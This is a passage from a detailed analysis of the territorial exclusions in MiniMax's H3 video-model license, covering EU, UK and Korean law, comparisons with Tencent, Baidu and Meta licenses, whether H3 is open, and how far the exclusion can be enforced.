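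These rules seem unlikely to be a serious obstacle for MiniMax. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The labeling duty falls on businesses that supply AI products or services, so it wouldn't normally apply to a designer who makes a clip with H3 for a client. MiniMax already sells API access in Korea, where it has to consider the same law.

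The use of real people's likenesses is probably a more serious concern. After a wave of sexual deepfakes, many of them showing students, South Korea made it a crime in 2024 to possess or watch such videos, as well as to make them. H3 can put a person from a reference photograph into a new scene, and someone who runs it at home can do this without MiniMax's filters. MiniMax could reasonably worry about such misuse. But the Korean law on these videos is already clear, so "regulatory uncertainty" describes the problem poorly, and waiting for more clarity wouldn't stop anyone from misusing the weights.

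Other Chinese companies have also changed their minds about excluding Korea without a change in the law. Tencent excluded the country from the license for a preview of its Hy3 language model in April, according to 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*, a ZDNet Korea report. In July, it released the finished model under Apache 2.0, which has no territorial limits. Baidu excluded Korea, the EU and the UK from the license for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base on November 5, then released a preview of ERNIE 5.5 Flash under Apache 2.0 that month.

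The Tencent and Baidu releases are language models, and MiniMax says that video raises harder questions. Even so, the releases show that the AI Basic Act doesn't prevent Chinese companies from offering open weights in Korea. A company that considered the law a serious obstacle in early November would probably still be worried about it a few weeks later.

Baidu's earlier license supports one part of MiniMax's account, that it excluded Europe and Korea for different reasons from the United States. Baidu excluded the same three territories but not the United States, and it isn't a defendant in the Hollywood lawsuit over Hailuo. The overlap could also mean that Chinese companies are copying one another's lists, since Tencent had a similar one before H3 came out. A lawyer who starts from another company's license may leave a country on the list without studying its law.

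### The United Kingdom

Of the three exclusions, the UK's is the hardest to explain by AI regulation alone, because the UK has no general AI law. Regulators apply existing laws to AI, including those on privacy, online safety and consumer protection. Creating a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent is a crime, but that law applies to the person who makes the image, whichever model they use.

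Copyright policy is less settled. In December 2024, the British government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, writers and film-makers objected, and by March 2026 the government no longer supported the plan but hadn't chosen a replacement. The proposal concerned training in the UK, though, and MiniMax hasn't suggested that it trained H3 there, so a new exception for training might do little for the company.

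The more important question for MiniMax is whether bringing a finished model into the UK infringes copyright. The High Court in London considered this in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, which licenses photographs, claimed Stability had infringed its copyright by training the model on Getty's pictures. It dropped that claim during the trial because it couldn't show the training had taken place in the UK.

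Getty continued with a claim of *secondary infringement*. British law prohibits importing or distributing an article that someone knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Getty argued that the model was such an article even though Stability had trained it abroad. If this argument had succeeded, a company could have been liable for offering a model in the UK no matter where it had trained it, including a Chinese company that publishes weights for people in the UK to download.

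The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected the claim in November 2025. She accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as a file of model weights. But an infringing copy has to contain a copy of the work, or have once contained one. Training on Getty's pictures had changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but the weights had never stored the pictures, so the model was not an infringing copy.

This ruling should have encouraged MiniMax to include the UK. It suggests that downloading a foreign-trained model there doesn't import an infringing copy, as long as the weights don't store the copyrighted works. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over early versions of Stable Diffusion that sometimes reproduced its watermark. A similar claim could still be a concern for MiniMax, since H3 drew a legible copy of a sportswear company's logo in one of its own demonstrations.

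But in December 2025, Smith allowed Getty to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy, so a developer needs to check whether the Court of Appeal has ruled before relying on her judgment. A reversal would make publishing weights in the UK much riskier for any company that had trained on copyrighted works without permission. Smith's decision also depended on the evidence about Stable Diffusion, and another court could find that H3 had memorized parts of its training videos.

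The Getty case therefore gives MiniMax a plausible reason to exclude the UK from the license while still selling API access there. Downloading H3 in the UK brings a copy of the model into the country, whereas an API user there can receive a clip while the model stays on a server abroad. The clip itself could still infringe copyright. MiniMax has never mentioned the case when explaining the exclusion, so this reason is an inference from the law.

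MiniMax's stated reason still fits the UK, which has no AI law, but only on copyright. It partly fits the EU, because of copyright and labeling rules, but most of the AI Act applies to MiniMax regardless. It fits South Korea least, because the country's main AI law is fairly clear and the penalties are small.

### Other explanations

Some coverage attributes the whole exclusion to the American lawsuit. According to the CBINEWS headline, copyright problems forced MiniMax to cancel the open release in Europe as well as the United States, but the article only quotes Ryan Lee's explanation for the American exclusion and gives no separate evidence about Europe. The lawsuit might still have made MiniMax more cautious everywhere, because a company already defending one expensive copyright case has good reason to avoid another in London or Munich, even one it thinks it would win.

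The *South China Morning Post* offered a broader version of this explanation in August, according to 박. It said Chinese AI companies were tightening their licenses in major markets because of lawsuits over training data and AI-generated content. The risk of lawsuits explains the size of the excluded markets better than regulation does. Copyright owners are most likely to sue where a lot of money is at stake, and a company can exclude those places and still get publicity from an open release elsewhere.

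The Chinese technology site 快科技 blamed Korea in *韩国网友不满：中国开源AI大模型不能授权给韩国人用* (2026), writing that Korea had copied the EU's excessive regulation and that Chinese companies were only obeying local law. The article doesn't identify a rule that prohibits open weights, and the AI Basic Act has no such rule. Chinese companies may want to avoid the Act's duties, but excluding Korea for that reason is a business decision, not a legal requirement.

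Kim Hyun-ju of KOSA, Korea's AI and software industry association, was more cautious. Kim told ZDNet Korea that license terms can change from one model to the next within weeks, even at the same company, and that it is hard to be sure why Korea was excluded because the companies haven't explained it. MiniMax did give a reason, as Kim notes in the same article, but a Korean developer can't tell from its single sentence about the UK and Korea which rule would have to change. Kim advised checking the license for each version of a model, even if the name stays the same.

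Korean officials had suggested a strategic motive before H3 came out. On July 20, Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon warned that Chinese companies might close their open models once they had achieved their aims. A company could attract developers with free models, then restrict the models once developers depended on them. Korea has reason to worry about this. 김 cites a study of 1,845 new language models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, which found that 49.3% were based on Chinese models, up from 1.2% in 2023.

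That doesn't describe H3 well, because MiniMax excluded Korea from the first day, before any Korean company could have built a business on the weights. If MiniMax had wanted to make Korean developers dependent on H3, it would have done better to let them use the model first.

The commercial motive that 钛媒体 suggests is more convincing, but the exclusion only adds the chance to charge small companies, which pay nothing in Japan or Canada. MiniMax could have charged large European and Korean companies anyway, because the $20 million threshold would apply to them if the license covered them. It hasn't announced a fee for hobbyists who apply for access.

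## Do other licenses exclude regions, and is H3 still an open model?

MiniMax published weights for several other models in 2026, including two language models, a music model and an image model. Of these, only the license for the image model, H3-Image, appears to exclude the same four territories as H3's. Tencent and Meta had excluded the EU from some of their licenses since 2024, but neither excluded the United States.

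### MiniMax's other models

MiniMax's license for its language model M2.7 grants rights to "any person obtaining a copy" of the files, regardless of location (MiniMax, 2026). Any commercial use requires written authorization, but personal projects and noncommercial academic research are expressly free. A researcher in Edinburgh, who has no permission to run H3, could therefore study M2.7 without asking anyone. MiniMax had already drafted a research exception when it wrote the H3 license, and apparently chose not to include it.

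The license for M3, which came out in June, has no territorial limit either, and it is easier on businesses. MiniMax requires authorization only if the products and services that use M3 bring in more than $20 million a year. Smaller businesses just have to send a one-time notice by email and display the model's name. In *Thank you team for the improved license*, a thread on M3's discussion board, one user credited MiniMax with listening to complaints about M2.7. Another sympathized with Ryan Lee over the "grief" in earlier threads, and two months later Lee was answering complaints about H3.

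The evidence that Music 3, the music model, excludes no regions is weaker. Comfy's summary of the license lists duties to credit MiniMax and maintain safeguards but no excluded territory. Comfy also leaves out H3's excluded territories, so the omission is weak evidence. The absence of news reports about a Music 3 exclusion is slightly better evidence, because H3's exclusion was reported in three languages within days. A developer in Paris would still need to read the Music 3 license before relying on it.

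| Model | What it generates | Excluded territories | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2.7 | Text | None | License text |
| M3 (June) | Text | None | License text |
| H3 (August) | Video with sound | US, EU, UK, South Korea | Clauses quoted by Atlas Cloud |
| Music 3 (August) | Music | None reported | Comfy's summary |
| H3-Image (November) | Still images | US, EU, UK, South Korea | EconoTimes' report |

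### Why treat music differently?

The difference between H3 and the language models fits MiniMax's explanation that video faces more complicated rules than text or code. The explanation doesn't mention music, which is harder to reconcile with it.

If general copyright risk had decided the list, Music 3 would be an obvious model to restrict. The Munich ruling against OpenAI was about song lyrics, and the largest record companies sued two American AI music services, Suno and Udio, in 2024. A cautious lawyer could have found at least as many reasons to exclude Germany and the United States from a music model's license as from a video model's.

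The Hollywood lawsuit explains the American part of the pattern much better. The studios complain about pictures and videos of their characters. Unlike Music 3, H3-Image can draw characters such as Darth Vader. According to its announcement, MiniMax also built H3-Image on H3 and offers it through Hailuo, the service at the center of the case. Any objection the studios might have to H3's training material would probably extend to H3-Image.

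No studio is known to have sued MiniMax in the EU, the UK or South Korea. One relevant legal difference in the EU is that the European Commission doesn't normally count a model that only composes music as a general-purpose model, so MiniMax may not have to meet the AI Act's documentation and copyright requirements for Music 3. But it does have to meet them for M3, which it released in Europe anyway. The Act's labeling rules cover synthetic audio as well as video, so they apply to both kinds of model.

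The use of people's likenesses is a more convincing reason. An image editor can put a real person into an invented scene, much as H3 can. A music model might imitate a singer's voice, but it can't make the sexual deepfakes that Britain and South Korea have criminalized.

### Tencent's clause

Tencent was excluding the EU, the UK and South Korea long before H3. The list appears at the top of its license for HunyuanVideo, a video model released on December 3, 2024. Tencent (2025) used the same list in January 2025 for a model that makes 3D objects, and in September for Hunyuan Image 3.0. Tencent had excluded South Korea before the country's parliament passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, although the bill was already under discussion.

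The exclusion confused people then too. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on Comfy's forum, Arunderan asked whether someone in the EU could make videos with HunyuanVideo and put them on YouTube. Arunderan had heard a rumor that a popular AI video maker had taken down a clip over the license. The post doesn't confirm the rumor, but it shows how a ban on Outputs can discourage people even if nobody enforces it.

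H3's license resembles the one for Hunyuan Image 3.0 in more than its list of verbs. The two documents follow the same order, down to the numbering of individual clauses:

- Section 3(a) of Tencent's license requires anyone who shares the model to include a copy of the agreement. In H3's license, this is section III.1.
- The ban on improving other AI models is section 5(b) in Tencent's license and V.3 in H3's. In both, the territorial ban comes next.
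- In section 6(d), Tencent "claims no rights in Outputs You generate" and makes users "solely responsible" for them. In VI.4, MiniMax "claims no rights over the Outputs you generate" and makes users "entirely responsible".
- Both licenses end with Hong Kong law and Hong Kong courts, in section 9 and section IX.

These matches make a shared template more likely. Using one would be a clear change for MiniMax, which adapted its licenses for M2.7 and M3 from the MIT License, a few paragraphs of standard open-source terms.

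MiniMax may have copied the EU, the UK and South Korea from the template without considering them, and added only the United States. The music model is some evidence against this. Comfy mentions "safeguard obligations" in the Music 3 license, which sound like the duties in section V.5 of H3's license and have no equivalent in M3's. If MiniMax also used the new template for Music 3 but removed the territories, it must have considered the list. The full Music 3 license would show whether it did this.

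MiniMax changed some of Tencent's terms. Tencent requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to get special permission, which affects only the very largest, whereas H3's $20 million revenue threshold affects many medium-sized studios. MiniMax also invites people in the excluded territories to apply for a separate license, an offer that Tencent's license for Hunyuan Image 3.0 doesn't contain.

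On December 1, 2026, 快科技 reported that Korean internet users had noticed that recent licenses from Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent excluded South Korea. The users suspected that the companies were targeting Koreans.

### Meta's test is about people

Meta took a different approach and excluded only people and companies based in the EU. In September 2024, it released Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight models that included two that could interpret images as well as text. Meta's terms withheld the rights to those two from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Meta used the same restriction for Llama 4 in April 2025. It had told the news outlet Axios in July 2024 that European regulation was too unpredictable, and MiniMax made a similar argument two years later.

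The table compares the three sets of terms.

| | H3 | Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0 | Meta's multimodal Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded places | US, EU, UK, South Korea | EU, UK, South Korea | EU |
| What counts | Where someone uses the model | Where someone uses the model | Where a person is domiciled or a company has its main place of business |
| Outputs | Licensees may not use or show them in the excluded places | Same | No territorial limit |
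| Customers of a product built on the model | May not use it in the excluded places | Same | May use it in the EU |
| Separate permission for excluded people | By application | Not offered in the license | Not offered in the license |

Meta's terms use the residence test that some of MiniMax's statements seem to imply, while H3's license depends on where the model is used. A designer who lives in Paris and spends a week in Tokyo may run H3 there, but Meta's terms don't allow the same person to run Llama 4 anywhere. An American consultant working in Berlin for a week may run Llama 4 there but not H3.

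Meta also made an exception for the end users of products. Its license keeps European developers from using the weights, but an American company can build an app on Llama 4 and offer it to customers in Germany, who don't need any rights in the model. H3's public license doesn't allow an Indian company to offer those customers an app built on H3.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to MiniMax, because Llama models read images but produce only text, so Meta had no reason to worry about where people would show generated videos. Still, Meta's terms are a useful example of a narrower exclusion. MiniMax could have withheld the weights from developers in the four territories and let everyone else show their clips anywhere.

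### Was H3 the first to exclude the United States?

H3 is probably the first major open-weight model whose license excludes the United States, but nobody has confirmed it. The claim seems to have started with Shinku, who wrote on Hugging Face that H3 was "probably the first model prohibited in USA" and added "if I read it correctly". The one person who replied did not say whether this was right.

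Tencent left the United States off its lists of excluded regions in 2024 and 2025, and so did Baidu in November 2026, three months after H3. ifeng wrote in August that people can usually use Chinese open models anywhere in the world, and that any restrictions tend to concern commercial use. It described H3 as a clear departure from this pattern.

However, Hugging Face hosts millions of models, many under licenses that their developers wrote themselves, and one of those licenses may well have excluded Americans earlier without anyone noticing. It is much safer to claim only that no comparably prominent model had such a license before H3. MiniMax excluded Americans again with H3-Image in November, making it the only major developer known to have done so twice.

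### Is H3 open?

The most developed criticism came from Hugging Face user Slyrox, who wrote in MiniMax's license discussion that public weights are "not meaningfully open if many of the developers they were advertised to" can't legally use them. Slyrox thanked MiniMax for explaining the terms but asked why it had built up so much excitement about open weights without first making the restrictions clear.

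That complaint is about advertising as much as definitions, and Slyrox has a good case on advertising. MiniMax promised the weights at launch, days before the license took effect. In November, when it already knew how people had reacted to H3, MiniMax announced H3-Image. Under the heading "Open Weights. More to Build.", it wrote that it wanted to give developers and creators "the freedom to customize models". The announcement links to the download but doesn't mention that the license excludes thirty countries.

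H3 isn't open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, which forbids licenses from discriminating between people. The initiative's commentary on that rule allows a license to remind people of laws restricting software exports, but not to make those restrictions part of its own terms. MiniMax could argue that its license restricts places rather than people, but the export case is very similar. MiniMax also went further by excluding the United States even though no law is known to forbid Americans to use H3.

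The initiative's definition for AI systems also requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. MiniMax's application form does not meet this requirement, even if approval is automatic.

Removing the territorial limit wouldn't make H3 open source, because its other restrictions would remain. M3 isn't open source either, for similar reasons, yet its users thanked MiniMax for the license. Developers evidently accept many restrictions as long as they can use the model. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalog of software licenses, classes Tencent's license for Hunyuan Image 3.0 as "Source-available", meaning that anyone can obtain the material but not use it freely. H3's license belongs in the same category.

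"Open weights" has no comparable official definition, and press coverage generally accepted that label for H3. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model* praised H3 for topping a video ranking and called the $20 million threshold the "catch". Slyrox wanted the term to include a legal right to use the weights, at least for most of the people who hear about them. That is reasonable, but it would make the term hard to apply. H3 would be open to a developer in Jakarta but not to one in Chicago, and someone would have to decide how many developers a license could exclude before the model no longer counted as open.

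The AI newsletter The Batch treats openness as a matter of degree. *Minimax's State-of-the-Art Video Model Is Only Minimally Open* credits H3 with setting a new standard for generating and editing video, but calls the restrictions "unusual" and "unexpected". "Minimally" seems too harsh for a small studio in Jakarta, which can run H3 offline, train it on its own characters and sell the results without paying MiniMax. None of this is possible with a closed model such as Seedance 2.5. A studio in Chicago without a separate license can lawfully use H3 only through a hosted service, as it would a closed model, so even "minimally open" overstates how open H3 is there.

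Developers object to more than the territorial limit in licenses of this type. In *License...?*, a thread about one of Tencent's Hunyuan models, CyborgPaloma called the terms "predatory" and objected mainly to the ban on using the model to improve other models. H3's license has the same ban, which also applies outside the excluded regions.

MiniMax argues that without the exclusions it would have had to delay the weights for everyone, and for developers in most of the world this is a good argument. A studio in Jakarta would have gained nothing by waiting for the European Commission and a court in California. Developers in the excluded territories also benefit somewhat, because they can read the technical documentation and may be able to use hosted services that others build on H3 with MiniMax's permission.

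But this defends releasing H3 in only part of the world, not the advertising Slyrox objected to. MiniMax could have met that objection with one sentence in the launch announcement. Delay also wasn't the only alternative, since MiniMax could have limited the exclusion to the weights, as Meta did.

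## Can the exclusion be enforced?

MiniMax could probably enforce the exclusion against a company that has clients and a reputation to protect, but it has little practical power over someone who runs H3 at home. To stop that person, it would have to go to court, where it might struggle to prove that they agreed to the license or that copyright protects the weights.

### Can people in the excluded territories download H3?

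People in the excluded countries can almost certainly download the model. In MiniMax's license discussion, a commenter wrote that "nothing actually stops users in the sanctioned countries from downloading it". The copy of the model card that Xdp99 reposted supports this. It gives a single command for downloading the files and mentions no login, location check or agreement to accept first. Atlas Cloud's guide to the weights was written by someone who lives in one of the excluded countries and opened the LICENSE file, and it mentions no obstacle.

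Hugging Face lets developers require users to fill in a form before downloading a model. Meta's form for Llama asks users for their name and country and requires them to accept the license. If MiniMax had done the same, it would have a list of people who had agreed to its terms.

CBINEWS reported that some people could no longer download H3 normally, but it named no user and described no error message. It was probably rewording the Americans' complaint that ifeng had reported the evening before. Some downloads may also have failed because the files were large and demand was high, but that would have affected users in Japan, which the license doesn't exclude, as much as users in the United States.

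### Downloads and copies

H3 passed 24 million downloads and 300 public derivative models a little over three weeks after its release, according to 江. Hugging Face's counter makes the download figure believable. In mid-August, the page for Comfy's version showed 10,365,210 downloads in the previous month, although the weights had been public for only about two weeks. ComfyUI Wiki's *Comfy Is Now the Official Reseller of MiniMax H3 Commercial Licenses* (2026) reports nearly 20 million downloads of H3 through Comfy by August 30.

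Those numbers are now far out of date. On December 6, MiniMax announced 205 million downloads and 1,893 derivative repositories (鞭牛士Bianews, *MiniMax闫俊杰：H3累计下载量破2亿次，近30天约26次/秒*, 2026). Over the previous 30 days, H3 was downloaded about 26 times a second, or about 67 million times in total.

The number of people who downloaded the model is much smaller than the number of downloads. Hugging Face counts requests for files, and someone who uses ComfyUI needs four files for a single task. Companies that rent computing power may also download the model again for each new machine. If all 26 downloads a second were complete, even the smallest working set of 42.5 gigabytes would require transferring more than a terabyte every second, so many of these requests were probably partial or repeated. MiniMax gave no breakdown by country, so nobody can tell from the total how many people ignored the exclusion.

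If MiniMax added an access form to its own page now, people could still get the model from copies elsewhere. cusiman duplicated all 385 gigabytes of Comfy's version on Hugging Face. Another copy went from Comfy to ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, and from there to a server run by OneThingAI. Both copies name the H3 license, and the OneThingAI page links to it.

The license terms can also be omitted when someone reposts the files. *MiniMax H3 ref2va + VBVR subset* is a Hugging Face repository of six files taken from five other repositories, so that rented machines can load 41 gigabytes instead of hundreds. Its creator left out a license file, explaining that the source repositories declare no license. That is apparently wrong for Comfy's repository, which supplied two of the files, because both copies of it described above carry the license's name. Someone who finds only the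 six-file version would have to trace the files to their sources to learn that the license excludes the United States.

### Has a downloader agreed to anything?

To sue for breach of contract, MiniMax would have to prove that there was a contract. Software companies usually ask customers to click "I agree" because the click is good evidence of agreement. H3's users apparently don't have to click anything.

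In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded a free program by clicking a button, and the license terms were further down the page. A US federal appeals court held that they hadn't agreed to the terms, because a reasonable person wouldn't have noticed them. Someone whose copy of Diffusers fetched H3 automatically has an even better argument, since they may never have opened the model's page.

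The argument fails for people who knew about the terms. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the same court held a company to the terms of a free online database because it had seen them many times and kept using the service. A developer who has asked MiniMax on Hugging Face about the exclusion could hardly claim not to know about it. Hong Kong's contract law, which governs the H3 license, comes from English law and applies a similar test of whether the user had reasonable notice of the terms.

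Even with notice, the contract claim is weak against someone in Ohio, who gets nothing from the license. It is much stronger against a studio in Singapore that relies on the license at home and then shows a clip in Berlin. If the studio sells an app that displays "MiniMax H3" in the interface, as section IV.2 requires, the display is strong evidence that it accepted the license.

Courts normally award compensation for a breach of contract, so MiniMax would also have to show what it lost. A cartoon made in Manchester costs it almost nothing. It could ask for the price of a license, but it has announced no fee for hobbyists. In a case against a large advertising agency, a court could start from Comfy's commercial price. MiniMax could also ask the court to order the user to stop using the model.

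### Does copyright protect the weights?

A copyright claim would avoid the question of agreement, but it isn't settled whether a model's weights are protected by copyright at all.

The argument against copyright protection for H3's 33 billion parameters is that no person wrote them. A training program set them by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the model's errors, and nobody at MiniMax chose the individual values. American copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work alone doesn't earn protection, so spending heavily on training would not be enough.

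MiniMax could reply that the weights result from its engineers' creative choices about the design, the training material and the order of training. It could also call the weights part of a computer program, which American law defines broadly as instructions that a computer uses "directly or indirectly". This is a respectable argument, but an engineer's choices are hard to point to in a list of numbers, unlike a photographer's choices in a photograph.

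The answer may differ between the excluded territories:

- British law protects some works that have no human author and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. This gives MiniMax its best chance, although the government has considered abolishing the rule.
- EU law generally requires the author's own intellectual creation. A separate EU right protects investment in databases, but it is for European makers, so a company from Shanghai or Singapore couldn't normally rely on it.
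- South Korean law defines a work as a creative expression of human thoughts or emotions, which is a poor description of model weights.

Copyright more clearly covers the code and documentation that MiniMax's employees wrote. That wouldn't help MiniMax much against someone who took only the weights and ran them with ComfyUI's software.

Suing an American user would also be awkward for MiniMax while the Hollywood case continues. In April, it argued that an American court had no authority over it, but to sue the user it would have to ask one for help. The user's lawyers would want to know what H3 was trained on, as the studios do. The large fixed damages that the studios are claiming are also generally available only to owners who registered their copyright in the United States before the infringement began. Without a registration for H3, MiniMax would have to prove its losses or the user's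 profits.

### A Hong Kong judgment in Ohio or Seoul

Section IX gives Hong Kong's courts exclusive jurisdiction, so MiniMax would normally have to bring a contract claim there. If a user in Ohio ignored the case, MiniMax could win by default, but a Hong Kong judgment doesn't allow anyone to seize money from an American bank account.

MiniMax would have to ask an American court to recognize the Hong Kong judgment. The United States has no treaty with Hong Kong on this, so state law applies. Many states recognize foreign judgments for money, but the user could object that the Hong Kong court had no authority over them. If that court's authority came only from section IX, the American court would still have to decide whether the user had accepted the license, even after MiniMax had paid for a case in Hong Kong.

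Before enforcing a Hong Kong judgment, a court in Seoul would check whether the Hong Kong court had jurisdiction, whether the user received proper notice, and whether Hong Kong treats Korean judgments similarly. It could also refuse a judgment that conflicts with Korean public policy. A hobbyist might have further protection as a consumer, since Korean law limits businesses' ability to make consumers fight cases abroad.

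MiniMax would find it easier to collect from the studio in Singapore, because Singapore has a procedure for registering Hong Kong judgments. The exclusion is therefore easiest to enforce against people outside the excluded territories, who have accepted the license and could lose their rights under it.

The jurisdiction clause also forces MiniMax to choose between two arguments. The company can sue a user in Ohio for copyright infringement in an American court, arguing that the user never had a license. But if it argues that the user accepted the license, the user can reply that section IX requires disputes to be resolved in Hong Kong.

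### Termination and indemnity

Atlas Cloud doesn't describe a termination clause in the H3 license, but there probably is one. Tencent's similar license for Hunyuan Image 3.0 lets Tencent end the agreement after a breach and requires the user to delete the model. Such a clause would have no effect on someone in Ohio, who has no rights under the H3 license, but the studio in Singapore could lose a model its business depends on because it showed one advertisement in Berlin.

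The duty to compensate MiniMax for other people's claims (section VI.3) could be expensive. If the studio made a Spider-Man commercial and Disney sued both companies, MiniMax could send the studio its legal bill. Atlas Cloud mentions no cap on the amount. The studio couldn't easily recover the money from MiniMax, because MiniMax provides the model without any warranty (section VII.2).

Nanonoble's counterclaim against the Hollywood studios shows that MiniMax is willing to use indemnity clauses. But the indemnity in the H3 license applies only if a third party brings a claim, so using the model in an excluded country isn't enough to trigger it. To enforce it, MiniMax must also show that the user accepted it, as with the territorial promise.

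### Who takes a real risk?

A hobbyist in Manchester who makes cartoons offline is very unlikely to hear from MiniMax. The company receives no data from a local copy and would have to spend far more on lawyers than it could recover. The hobbyist would be easier to identify after using MiniMax's method for making 2K video, which requires a MiniMax account and sends the locally made clip to the company's servers. MiniMax could then see that a customer in Manchester was probably running the weights, and it could close the account without going to court.

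The hobbyist could also point out that Comfy, MiniMax's reseller, encouraged the download, and that ComfyUI Wiki said noncommercial use was still free for anyone. Neither statement changes the license, but a court would find it harder to conclude that someone who believed them infringed deliberately.

A funded company in Chicago has more to worry about, even if MiniMax never sues. Agencies commonly promise clients that they have the rights to everything they deliver. If an agency ran the weights without permission and the client's lawyer rejects the advertisement, as in Atlas Cloud's example, the agency has to remake it and may not get paid. An investor or a buyer of the company could also ask, years later, whether it had permission. Hong Kong law generally allows six years to sue for breach of contract, so the risk remains after a few months without a claim.

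A hosting platform's risk depends on what it hosts. MiniMax itself uploaded the official files to Hugging Face. If it objected to somebody else's copy, it could send a takedown notice under American copyright law. Platforms usually comply because this protects them from liability, so MiniMax might get the copy removed without proving that copyright covers weights. Meta used takedown notices in 2023, after its first LLaMA model leaked. GitHub removed a tool for downloading the weights, but copies of the weights continued to circulate.

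A company that sells access to H3 from its own servers takes the largest risk. It advertises the model by name, has customers and revenue, and can't rely on Comfy's standard license. MiniMax also has a commercial reason to act against the company, which competes with MiniMax's API.

### Do only companies comply?

The NVIDIA team's authorization and the market for Comfy's licenses support the commenter's prediction that "only companies will comply". So does the lack of any practical threat to people at home, many of whom have probably never heard of the exclusion.

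But some individuals do try to comply. In the same discussion, developers writing under names that other developers could recognize asked about licenses for hobbyists and for research outputs. Being publicly visible may matter as much as being a company, since someone who wants to publish work based on H3 can't rely on going unnoticed.

Working in public doesn't guarantee compliance either. 江 describes two well-known projects with ties to excluded territories. The Italian programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, wrote software that runs H3 on Apple computers, and FastVideo, a project from a laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, made the model faster. Both may have separate licenses, though 江 doesn't discuss this. If they don't, the developers evidently weren't worried about doing this work publicly.

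There are no known reports of MiniMax suing anyone over the exclusion, having a copy removed or revoking a license, although a private warning letter might never become public. At the December event, 鞭牛士Bianews reported, MiniMax celebrated the 205 million downloads and the more than 100 universities and laboratories worldwide that use H3. If it later sued an American researcher, the researcher's lawyer would ask how many of those downloads and institutions were in the United States.
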